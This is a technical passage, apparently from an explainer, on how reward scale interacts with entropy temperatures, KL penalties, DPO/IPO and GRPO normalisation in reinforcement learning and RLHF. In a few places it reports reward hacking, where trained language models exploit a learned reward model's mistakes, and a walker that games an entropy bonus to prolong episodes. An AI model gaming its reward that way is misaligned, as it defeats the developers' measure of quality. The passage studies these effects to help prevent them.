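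The exact derivation solves for a separate multiplier at every time step, working backwards from the end of the task. The practical algorithm keeps a single α and updates it one gradient step at a time, which is guaranteed to converge only under convexity assumptions that neural networks violate. Even so, in Haarnoja and colleagues' simulations, automatic tuning performed well on all the tasks, as did a version with the temperature tuned by hand for each task. They also used the algorithm to teach a real four-legged robot to walk in about two hours. Searching over temperatures would have required many more hours of training, with more falls.

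### Targets, starting values and floors

The target entropy is not measured in units of reward, so it can stay the same when rewards are rescaled. Someone still has to choose it, and with the target above, the agent gives up 10% of the best reward at every scale.

The default in the follow-up paper is −1 for each action dimension. If actions range from −1 to 1, a uniform distribution has entropy log 2 = 0.69 per dimension, and −1 corresponds to spreading the actions evenly over 18% of the range. The number was a rule of thumb, and others have chosen differently. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FLASHSAC*, specify the standard deviation σ that they want the actions to have and compute the target from the entropy of a Gaussian:

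H̄ = ½|A| log(2πeσ²)

Here |A| is the number of action dimensions. They use σ = 0.15 throughout, which gives a target entropy of −0.48 per dimension, whereas the older default corresponds to σ = 0.09. In four simulated tasks with robot hands and humanoids, values of σ from 0.05 to 0.25 led to similar final scores. This suggests the exact target often matters little, at least for algorithms that, like theirs, also normalise rewards and add separate exploration noise.

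Automatic tuning makes the final policy independent of reward scale, but the scale still affects the policy during training. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) note in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* that the official implementation starts α at 1 with a learning rate of 0.0003. If log α changes by 0.0003 per update, α takes about 2,600 updates to fall from 1 to 0.455, the right temperature for c = 1. For c = 0.1, α takes about 10,300 updates to reach the right temperature, and the policy is too random until then. For c = 10, it takes about 5,000 updates, and the policy is too predictable until then, at the stage when exploration matters most.

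The unit test from the previous section shows that the starting α is in points, so it must scale in proportion to the rewards. Entropy has no unit, so λ in the update rule for α above is also in points and must scale the same way. If a program instead adds a multiple of the entropy gap to log α, that multiple doesn't need rescaling, because equal steps in log α multiply α by equal factors.

No starting temperature suits every task. Yu and colleagues found that starting at 0.1 instead of 1 helped standard soft actor-critic on a two-legged walker and a lunar lander. The lower value hurt variants of the algorithm on a harder walking course and a car-racing task, which seem to need a lot of early exploration.

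Some programs also keep α above a fixed floor, which is measured in points, like the rewards. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang, 2026) trains an underwater robot with eight thrusters to follow a pipeline. Its version of soft actor-critic has a target entropy of −1.8 and a floor of 0.018 on α, and it multiplies rewards by 0.1 when computing the critic's targets. By the scaling law, the floor therefore acts like a floor of 0.18 on the original rewards, and changing the multiplier would change that equivalent value.

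A floor has no effect while the tuned temperature stays above it. In the two-action problem with the target at p = 0.9, a floor of 0.018 takes effect when c drops below about 0.04. At c = 0.01 the tuned temperature would be 0.0046, but the floor keeps it at 0.018, so the better action gets a probability of 0.64 instead of the target 0.9.

### Entropy as a reward for staying alive

Soft actor-critic uses entropy in two places. When updating the policy, it adds the policy's entropy in the current state to the objective, which keeps the action distribution from collapsing. It also adds future entropy to the value estimates, as if it were part of the environment's reward. Yu and colleagues argue that this second use causes problems in tasks that can end.

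The simplest example is a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode stops. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only values of 0.8 or more move it right. A uniformly random policy has entropy 0.69, so with α = 0.2 it earns a bonus of 0.14 per step. Acting randomly therefore yields a net reward of +0.09 per step, so the agent does better by never finishing. Going straight to the right end would confine its actions to a tenth of their range, where the entropy is −1.6 and the bonus becomes a penalty of 0.32 per step.

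The same problem arose in the button example, where adding a constant to every reward made it best never to end the episode. Here, whether it occurs depends on the reward scale. If the chain's rewards were ten times larger, a random step would lose 0.5 in reward and gain 0.14 from the entropy bonus, so the agent would do better to leave.

In experiments with α fixed at 0.2, soft actor-critic made almost no progress on the chain. With automatic tuning it eventually succeeded every time, but it learned more slowly than versions without the distortion, because α first had to fall far enough for the bonus to drop below 0.05. The same effect appeared in a more natural task, in which a two-legged walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. One walker learned to do the splits and stay there, which prolonged the episode and let it keep collecting the entropy bonus. It was still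 doing the splits at 2 million steps, although the bonus had largely decayed by 1.2 million.

The entropy bonus can also be negative. Under the default target, a trained policy has negative entropy, so the bonus reduces the reward at every step. With eight action dimensions and α = 0.1, meeting the target subtracts 0.8 per step, which could lead an agent to end episodes too early.

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. One subtracts a running average from the entropy bonus so that it averages zero. The other removes entropy from the value estimates but keeps it in the policy update. Across a large set of simulated control tasks, the second remedy usually did as well as the standard algorithm or better, though it made little difference on Ant and three other standard locomotion tasks. Some of its gains came in tasks that never end, where a constant bonus would be harmless. Removing the bonus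 may have helped there because it changes with α, which keeps changing the values the critic has to learn, and because it differs between states, which can draw the agent away from the task.

Removing entropy from the values eliminates the effect of reward scale that builds up over future steps, but scale still matters because the policy update still compares Q with α.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, keep future entropy but estimate it separately. One critic, Q_r, predicts future reward, and another, Q_e, predicts future entropy. The policy maximises

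Q_r(s, a) + α[−log π(a|s) + Q_e(s, a)].

Since α appears in neither critic's target, changing it no longer disturbs what the critics learn. The separation also keeps the units of reward and entropy apart. For a given policy, scaling up the rewards scales up Q_r and leaves Q_e unchanged, so the two are combined only through α.

Ordinary tuning sets a target for the entropy of the current step. The second critic lets Zhan and colleagues instead set a target for the discounted total entropy over the whole future, ρH̄/(1 − γ), where H̄ is the usual target per step and ρ is an adjustable factor. An agent can then act more randomly where randomness does the least harm. Adding this to a strong variant of soft actor-critic raised the average final return on Ant from 7,086 to 8,640, and on a simulated humanoid from 10,829 to 12,542. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the improvement from 3,660 to 3,901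 was smaller than the variation between runs.

The humanoid result is harder to interpret, because ρ was 20 for that task and for one other walking robot, but 1 elsewhere. Those robots fall over easily when they act randomly, and since H̄ is negative, a larger ρ means less randomness. Some of the gain might therefore come from a better target for that robot. The Ant result doesn't have this problem. The method also doesn't remove the distortion in episodic tasks, since the policy still maximises future entropy along with reward.

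Instead of tuning α, an algorithm can keep it fixed and rescale the returns to a standard size, as the game-playing agent DreamerV3 does.

### What choices reveal about the size of rewards

The scaling law also limits what inverse reinforcement learning can recover from someone's choices. If a person takes the better of two options 73% of the time, the softmax formula gives Δ/α = 1. The gap in value might be 1 with a temperature of 1, or 10 with a temperature of 10, and we could not tell which from any number of further choices.

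Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that inferred rewards need to match a person's real motives if the goal is to understand those motives, but not if it is only to imitate behaviour. The missing scale is a particular problem when comparing people. If a second person takes the better option 99.995% of the time, their Δ/α is ten times the first person's. They may care ten times as much about the outcome, or they may choose more carefully.

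Psychologists run into the same problem when they fit learning models to choices in experiments. A typical model has a learning rate, a temperature and sometimes a weight w that converts a payment into subjective value:

V ← V + η(wr − V), with choice probabilities proportional to exp(V/α)

van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, show that such a model has no unique solution unless the researcher fixes either the weight or the temperature. By the induction used earlier for Q-learning, values that start at zero grow in proportion to w, so choices depend only on w/α. (The paper works with the inverse temperature and prints its ratio to the weight, but its own equations imply the product, which is w/α.) The learning rate doesn't suffer from this ambiguity. Any trait that correlates with the fitted temperature, however,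 could equally well reflect differences in how much people value the reward.

Different names in the literature can obscure this equivalence. *Modeling flexible behavior in childhood to adulthood shows age-dependent learning mechanisms* (2020) calls the inverse temperature "value sensitivity", while other studies fix the temperature at 1 and call the weight on rewards "reward sensitivity". The two parameters are the same number when values start at zero and there is only one kind of reward.

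This affects a long-running question about depression. One of its main symptoms is anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure. In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) asked whether people with anhedonia respond less to rewards or learn from them more slowly. They reanalysed 392 sessions of a task in which a long or short mouth appeared on a face for a tenth of a second and participants reported which it was. Correct answers were rewarded 75% of the time for one length and 30% for the other, so people who learned from the rewards came to favour the answer rewarded more often. The fitted model had a reward sensitivity and a learning rate, but no separate temperature.

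Participants with higher anhedonia scores tended to have lower reward sensitivity, but the scores showed no clear relation to the learning rate. The fitted sensitivity is w/α, so a lower value could mean that rewards mattered less to these participants or that their choices were noisier. The model's choice rule helps to separate these explanations because, besides learned values, it includes a term for following the instructions, which favours the correct answer whatever the reward. Extra noise would shrink both terms, whereas a weaker response to reward would shrink only the learned-value term. This assumes that anhedonia doesn't change how closely people follow instructions.

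Even sensitivity and learning rate are hard to tell apart, because a change in one can partly offset a change in the other. Their fitted values had a correlation of −0.41, which Huys and colleagues attribute at least partly to this trade-off. They found no strong evidence that either parameter differed between groups, such as depressed and healthy participants.

Later results differ in direction. *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* (2021) found that among people with depression, more severe anhedonia was associated with a lower learning rate and higher sensitivity to outcomes, roughly the reverse of the 2013 result. Neither association appeared when the analysis included people without depression. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (2026) reports the finding in its title and describes the link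 between anhedonia and reward behaviour as unclear.

Better statistical methods can help separate choice noise from the learning rate. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* (2022) found the most reliable parameters in a fairly simple model that used reinforcement sensitivities instead of a temperature, and suggests that such models make this separation easier. But these methods can't recover the size of the reward itself. Larger payments can't either, as long as subjective value is proportional to payment, because they multiply w/α by a known factor without separating w from α. To separate them, the researcher needs a second quantity in the choice rule whose size they already know or are willing to assume.

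## KL penalties in training from human feedback

When people train a language model from human feedback, they usually weigh reward against distance from a reference policy instead of against entropy. They show annotators pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each annotator prefers. Then they fit a reward model to these choices, a network that gives any answer a score, and train the language model to maximise

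J(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human preferences and is usually trained on answers generated by the reference policy. A very different kind of answer may get a high score by mistake, and training tends to make the language model produce more of these overrated answers, which is called reward hacking. How much the penalty limits this depends on the size of the scores relative to β.

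### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt whose possible answers y have rewards r(y). The best policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), then divided by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

To prove this, take the logarithm of π\* and insert it into the divergence of an arbitrary policy π from π\*:

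KL(π ‖ π\*) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − J(π)/β + log Z

Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

J(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π\*).

The left side is the training objective. On the right, β log Z is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends thinking of the whole procedure as an attempt to match the target distribution π\*.

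The penalty is closely related to the entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the identity

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(y)],

where the average is over answers drawn from π. A KL penalty is therefore an entropy bonus at temperature β plus an extra reward of β log π_ref(y), which favours answers that the reference policy finds likely. The scaling law carries over too: multiplying all rewards by c gives the same best policy as dividing β by c.

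The constant Z cancels when we compare two answers:

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β)

Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer with probability 0.01 and a worse answer otherwise, and the good answer's reward is 1 higher. The table shows the best policy for β = 0.1 when all rewards are multiplied by c.

| Factor c | Odds of the good answer multiply by | Its final probability | KL divergence from the reference |
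|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.027 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 148 | 0.60 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 22,026 | 0.996 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 0.9999998 | 4.61 |

The trained model almost always gives the good answer with the original rewards, but if the rewards are halved and β stays the same, it gives the bad answer 40% of the time.

A published β is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know the size of the rewards. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tried values from 0.03 to 0.15 for training against learned reward models without their main modifications. For an experiment on school mathematics problems, they reused β = 0.05 without retuning it. A correct answer in that experiment earned up to 2 points, and correct formatting earned up to 3 more. If all these rewards were halved, the equivalent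 β would be 0.025.

Their smaller model solved 44% of the test problems with this penalty and 52% without it. Eight percentage points of accuracy are worth 0.16 points of reward, so at β = 0.05 the penalty cancels the gain if it takes about 3 extra units of KL divergence to get there. The result might mean that KL penalties are a bad idea for mathematics, or only that 0.05 was too much for rewards of this size. (Their larger model did about equally well either way.)

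### Where a learned reward gets its unit

A programmer who pays 2 points for a correct answer has chosen the unit. Nobody chooses it for a reward model, at least not directly. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, is the softmax choice rule at temperature 1, under which an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)])).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a fraction f of annotators prefer y₁, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(f/(1 − f)). A difference of 1 means an annotator prefers y₁ with a probability of about 73% (odds of e to 1). A learned reward therefore measures differences in quality in units of the annotators' noise.

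We can insert this difference into the odds formula:

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × (f/(1 − f))^(1/β)

Setting β = 1 multiplies the reference policy's odds by the annotators' odds, and β = 0.1 multiplies them by the tenth power of the annotators' odds. If 60% of annotators prefer an answer, their odds are 1.5 to 1, so β = 0.1 multiplies the reference policy's odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Even a mild preference changes the policy a lot at typical values of β.

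Sloppier annotation has the opposite effect. Suppose 90% of careful annotators prefer y₁, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.20. If half of the labels are coin flips instead, agreement falls to 70% and the difference falls to 0.85. To get the same policy from the noisier labels, β would have to be 2.6 times smaller. That correction is only right for this pair, because random labels compress large differences more than small ones. The same coin flips divide the difference by 2.0 for a pair with 60% agreement and by 4.3 for a pair with 99% agreement.

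"Noise" here also includes disagreement between people. Agreement of 73% could mean that every annotator is unsure, or that 73% are certain of one answer and 27% are certain of the other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify such a mixture of annotators, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. It also notes that human preferences are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores, in any unit, can reproduce circular preferences.

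### When everyone agrees

If all annotators prefer y₁, then f = 1 and the best-fitting reward difference Δ is infinite, because the training loss for such a pair, log(1 + exp(−Δ)), keeps falling as Δ grows. An infinite difference divided by any fixed β is still infinite, so the best policy never gives the losing answer.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains why unanimity is the normal case in preference data. A typical dataset contains one judgement per pair of answers, so a pair on which 60% of annotators would agree looks the same as one on which they all would.

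The problem is most direct in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO solves the formula for the best policy for the reward,

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z,

and puts this into the Bradley–Terry model, where log Z cancels. The policy's own probabilities now play the part of reward. To make the difference in reward infinite, training has to push the probability of the losing answer to zero, and β doesn't stop it.

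A separate reward model gives some protection. A single network has to fit many thousands of pairs, so it can't predict every label with certainty, and training stops long before any score becomes infinite. Ackermann and colleagues, for example, make a single pass over the data. But the reward scale then depends partly on when training stops.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed learning from preferences without converting them to rewards. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises the probability that annotators prefer the policy's answer, minus the KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so a unanimous preference counts for only a little more than a nearly unanimous one. In practice, IPO is a regression. Each comparison pushes the log-odds of the winner against the loser towards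 a value 1/(2β) higher than under the reference policy. If annotators split, with a fraction f preferring one answer, the pushes partly cancel, and the change in that answer's log-odds settles at (f − ½)/β.

The next table compares the two approaches at β = 0.1, assuming enough judgements per pair to know f.

| Annotators who prefer y₁ | Bradley–Terry reward difference | Change in log-odds with that reward | Change in log-odds with IPO |
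|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 5.0 |

An answer with reference probability 0.01 that wins every comparison ends up at 0.60 under IPO, since a change of 5.0 in log-odds multiplies its odds by 148. The unit is also fixed, because probabilities run from 0 to 1 on every dataset. However, IPO hardly distinguishes 90% agreement from 99%, which could matter if the rare dissenting answer is dangerous. The original paper offers proofs and some illustrative examples as evidence that IPO does better than DPO.

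Later work has tried to keep the rewards but make them finite. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) trains the policy to reproduce the reward differences of an explicit reward model, or adds a second divergence term to DPO. Both changes help avoid the degenerate solution, though the analysis covers only a single pair of answers. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term to the training of the reward model itself. As a predicted preference gets within ε of certainty, the push from this term grows like 1/ε, which keeps the difference in scores finite. The size of the scores then depends on the weight of the KL term, so their unit still comes from a setting that someone has to choose.

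In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) change what a score means by treating a preference as a judgement about how far each answer falls short of the best one available. They still use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn differences in scores into probabilities, so annotator noise also sets the unit of their scores.

### Normalised scores and adjustable penalties

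Reward models' raw scores are rarely used directly. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, list normalising them "for stability" as part of the standard recipe. Practitioners usually subtract the average score over some set of answers and divide by the standard deviation σ. Only the division affects the best policy, and it has the same effect as multiplying β by σ. If the raw scores of two reward models have standard deviations of 1 and 3, then β = 0.1 on the normalised scores is equivalent to 0.1 on the first model's raw scores and 0.3 on the second's.

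That is helpful if the second model's scores are larger only because it trained for longer. If they are larger because its annotators agreed more often, normalising throws that information away. (GRPO divides by a separate σ for each prompt, which also changes how prompts count against one another.)

Another option is to choose a KL divergence and let the algorithm find β. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on regularisation, describes how the first work on language models and human feedback did this in 2019. After each update, a controller compares the measured divergence with the target:

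e = (KL − KL_target)/KL_target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

β rises when the model's KL divergence from the reference model is above the target and falls when it is below. Like a target entropy, the target can stay the same when the scale of the rewards changes. In the example with two answers, a target of 2.09 leads to a probability of 0.60 at every reward scale c, and β settles at 0.2c.

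The controller takes time to find the right β, because each update changes β by at most 2%. If β starts at 0.2 and the rewards are ten times larger than expected, the controller needs at least 117 updates to reach the right value of 2, and the penalty is too weak until then. Some targets are also impossible to reach. The divergence in the example can't exceed log 100 = 4.61, its value when the model always gives the good answer, so a target of 5 would make β shrink forever.

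The divergence in the penalty can also fail to show how much of the reference policy's behaviour has disappeared, because it averages over the trained model's answers. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's answers instead, and it grows without limit as the model's probability of any of them approaches zero. When c goes from 1 to 2 in the example, the penalised divergence rises only from 4.56 to 4.61, but the forward divergence rises from 5.3 to 15.2. *ARMOR* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in real training runs, where raising β shrank the penalised divergence drastically while the forward divergence fell much more slowly.

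For tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, Dymetman suggests specifying the share of correct answers instead. If the reference policy is right with probability A and a correct answer earns 1, the best policy is right with probability μ when

β = 1 / [log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A)].

Reaching 90% accuracy requires β = 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it's right half the time. If it's already right 90% of the time, β is infinite, because no training is needed. The same β therefore leads to different accuracies for different starting models, even if the rewards are identical. An engineer can estimate the starting model's accuracy by checking a batch of its answers. If a correct answer earns c points instead of 1, β must be multiplied by c.

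According to Lambert, practice has moved away from controllers. A popular training library has deleted its controller, and another, open-instruct, uses a fixed β of 0.05. Many recipes for reasoning models and agents have no KL penalty. GLM-5's recipe dropped it to speed up improvement. Lambert reports the same of the Kimi models K2 and K3, although Ackermann and colleagues list K2 among the models that keep the penalty. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

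Developers can do without the penalty here partly because checks on whether an answer is correct are harder to exploit than a reward model's scores. Lambert adds that in long agent runs the more pressing problem is drift between the model being trained and the slightly different copy that generates its answers. Newer methods limit that drift directly. Still, *SAGE* (2026) summarises work in which weakening the penalty often made training unstable and led to reward hacking or less accurate single answers.

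When the KL coefficient β is 0, the objective has no penalty to weigh against the reward, so the reward scale affects training only through the size of the updates.

### Why the target contains so few answers

Because the formula for π\* is exponential in the reward divided by β, a small β can also remove variety from a model's answers. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give the example of two answers that the reference policy finds equally likely and whose rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the best policy makes the better answer e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. If training worked perfectly, the model would in practice give only the better answer.

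*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents a proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, which looks like the opposite result. The proof shows that the best policy gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference policy does. But that probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, too small for the answer ever to be seen. Whether variety survives in practice depends on differences in reward divided by β.

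If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factors cancel and their relative odds stay the same as under the reference policy. This is typical in mathematics, where all correct answers earn 1. A correct but unusual solution that was 50 times less likely than the standard one remains 50 times less likely, whatever the values of β and c.

If the less likely answer has the higher reward, there is a value of β at which the two become equally likely:

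β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The formula puts the switch at β = 0.13, and the trained policy switched from the first answer to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Doubling the rewards would move the switch to β = 0.26.

Their remedy changes the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely. It picks the good answer z that the reference policy finds most likely, where "good" means a reward above some threshold, and gives every good answer y the reward

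r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

Suppose two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, and β = 0.1. The rarer answer gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 50 ≈ 0.39, which multiplies its odds against the other answer by 50, making the two equally likely. The bonus is proportional to β, so it works at any reward scale. However, the threshold is in the same units as the rewards, so it has to change when they are rescaled, and the method ignores differences in reward above the threshold.

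In the simplest test, a language model with 3 billion parameters received a reward of 1 for answering "1" or "2" and 0 otherwise. Across a range of β, all but one of the runs with ordinary rewards ended up giving a single answer. With the modified rewards, many runs gave both answers about equally often while still answering correctly. Most of the collapsed runs chose "1", which was more likely under the starting model. But the formula for π\* can't explain a run that collapsed onto "2", because at equal rewards the best policy never favors the answer that was less likely at the start, so some of the collapse must come from how training proceeds.

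The benefits were smaller on realistic tasks. On creative questions, the score from a reward model not used in training rose from 1.32 with GRPO to 1.45 with the modified rewards, each with a standard error of about 0.1. A version that used the forward divergence as its penalty scored 1.60. In a search for drug-like molecules, the average number of good candidates rose from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. A broader measure of variety on the first task fell from 67 to 59.

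Dymetman's analysis of right-or-wrong rewards helps explain why training can lose more variety than the formula predicts. Without a penalty, any policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum reward of 1, even if it always repeats the same one. A small KL penalty breaks this tie. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed and the odds among correct answers unchanged. The filtered model would preserve a lot of variety, but a real network may be unable to represent it. Repeating one correct answer is easy to learn, while spreading probability over all correct answers in the right proportions is hard, and provably impossible for some networks and some tests of correctness. When β is small, even a slight advantage in correctness outweighs any difference in KL divergence, so training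 favors policies that are easy to learn and nearly always correct.

In a small example, each of the 27 possible answers is a sequence of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and an answer is correct if its first and last symbols match. The policy chooses the last symbol knowing only the middle one, so it can't represent the filtered model. With a reward of 1 and β = 0.5, the trained policy spread its probability over about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222 together, and at β = 0.1 it gave 97% to 000 alone. Multiplying the rewards by 5 at β = 0.5 would have the same effect as lowering β to 0.1. The same network could have come much closer to the filtered model, but far fewer of its answers would have been correct. Even a policy able to represent the filtered model collapsed when Dymetman trained it by gradient ascent with a small β, which is consistent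 with the runs that settled on "2".

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward. Its method divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. Outcomes worth 1 and 0.5 would get probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, as would outcomes worth 10 and 5. Adding a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point makes the scale of the rewards matter again.

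### Resetting the reference policy

Some training runs replace the reference policy from time to time with the current policy, so that the penalty starts again from zero. If each round reaches its optimum, the first one produces π₁ ∝ π_ref exp(r/β), where ∝ means "proportional to". The second round uses π₁ as its reference and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After n rounds,

πₙ ∝ π_ref exp(nr/β),

which is the best policy for the original reference and a coefficient of β/n. Resetting n − 1 times is therefore equivalent to multiplying the rewards by n. In the running example with β = 0.2, the good answer goes from 0.01 to 0.60 in the first round and to 0.996 in the second.

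Ackermann and colleagues derive this result and then show that it is incomplete. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a smaller reward model fitted to the choices of a larger one, which served as the "true" judge. With resets, a model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 78% of the time according to the judge, compared with 62% with a fixed reference model and a carefully tuned β. Two of the other three models also improved, by 8 and 16 percentage points, and the fourth stayed at 82%.

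Resets seem to do more than lower the effective β, since no fixed β did as well. Ackermann and colleagues also tried a schedule that kept the original reference and used β/n in round n, which has the same optimum as the resets in every round. The schedule beat a fixed β but not the resets. They also compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which should be about equivalent after five rounds. The scores from the training reward model were similar, but the judge's scores were clearly higher with resets.

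They suggest that long rounds let the policy settle in regions where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward, and where the reward model makes fewer mistakes. In their measurements, the gradient and the reward model's error both shrank late in each round. That explanation seems plausible, but resets had no consistent advantage on a second task, following general instructions, where they did slightly better than a tuned KL penalty for one model size and slightly worse for two. Penalising large gradients directly, with no KL term, did better than either method at all three sizes.

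### Dropping the reference policy or the size of the rewards

Using an entropy bonus alone would avoid keeping a reference policy in memory, but the best policy would then be proportional to exp(r(y)/α), without the factor π_ref(y). This is a serious loss for language, because nearly all possible answers are nonsense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10²³⁵ possible answers of 50 tokens. At α = 0.1, a sensible answer whose reward is higher by 1 is about 22,000 times as likely as any particular piece of nonsense. To be as likely as all the nonsense combined, its reward would have to be higher by about 54. A reference policy removes the problem by giving nonsense almost no probability to begin with.

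Çağatan and Akgün tested the entropy bonus on the same kind of summarisation task, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They divided the bonus by the length of the answer so that the model couldn't increase it just by writing more. For answers of 50 tokens, this reduces the necessary lead from 54 to about 1.1. At a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, all three models soon began to exploit the reward model, whatever the weight on entropy. A learning rate ten times lower made training stable for the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about as well with no entropy bonus. The middle model failed even at one-twentieth of the original rate. Each setting had only one run, so the middle model's result could be chance. The entropy bonus tended to rise in the runs that failed, so it wasn't discouraging the failures.

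The same paper shows that SimPO, another method with no reference policy, follows from the entropy objective with two practical additions. SimPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons and never generates its own answers during training, which may be why it succeeds without a reference policy.

Best-of-n selection draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. It involves no training, so the policy stays unchanged. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them by c makes no difference, nor does squaring them if they are all positive. In the running example, the good answer appears at least once in n draws with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This probability is 0.60 at n = 91 and 0.996 at about n = 540, whether the good answer leads by 1 point or by 0.001.

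The distance from the reference policy doesn't depend on reward scale either. The KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, and it is lower when the draws often repeat an answer. In the running example with n = 91, the bound is 3.5 and the divergence is 2.09. So n controls the distance from the reference policy, as β does, but has no unit. The method has to generate n answers for every one that a user sees, and it treats a large lead in reward the same as a trivial one. It also doesn't protect against a reward model that ranks a bad answer first, since a larger n makes the draws more likely to include such an answer.

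## Dividing by the standard deviation of a group of answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of answers to the same prompt, which makes the choice of reward scale almost irrelevant. It needs no critic because it compares each answer with the others in the group. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 for mathematical reasoning and later used it to train its R1 model, and it has since become a standard way to train reasoning models.

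### From rewards to advantages

GRPO handles each prompt in five steps:

1. The model writes a group of G answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A reward model or an automatic checker gives each answer i a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm computes the group's mean reward μ and its standard deviation σ = √(Σ(rᵢ − μ)²/G).
4. Each answer gets the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ.
5. The algorithm uses these advantages in a policy-gradient update, sometimes with a KL penalty.

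Suppose one of eight answers is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and σ is 0.331, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If the correct answer earns 10 instead, the mean is 1.25 and σ is 3.31, and the advantages are again 2.65 and −0.38. (Some programs divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute σ, which gives 2.47 and −0.35 at both scales.)

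The same cancellation happens with any rewards. Replacing r with ar + b, where a is positive, turns μ into aμ + b and σ into aσ, so

[(ar + b) − (aμ + b)]/(aσ) = (r − μ)/σ.

*ViRA* proves that a and b can differ between prompts, because the algorithm normalises each group separately. This is a stronger property than scale invariance. The points cancel in step 4, so neither η nor β has a unit that involves points, and neither needs converting when the rewards change.

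The division also discards the absolute size of the differences between rewards. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out that in a group of two, the better answer always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.001 or by 1,000. Larger groups preserve only the relative sizes of the gaps within a group, because the group's advantages have a mean square of exactly 1 whenever its rewards aren't all equal.

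### One scale for each prompt or one for the whole batch

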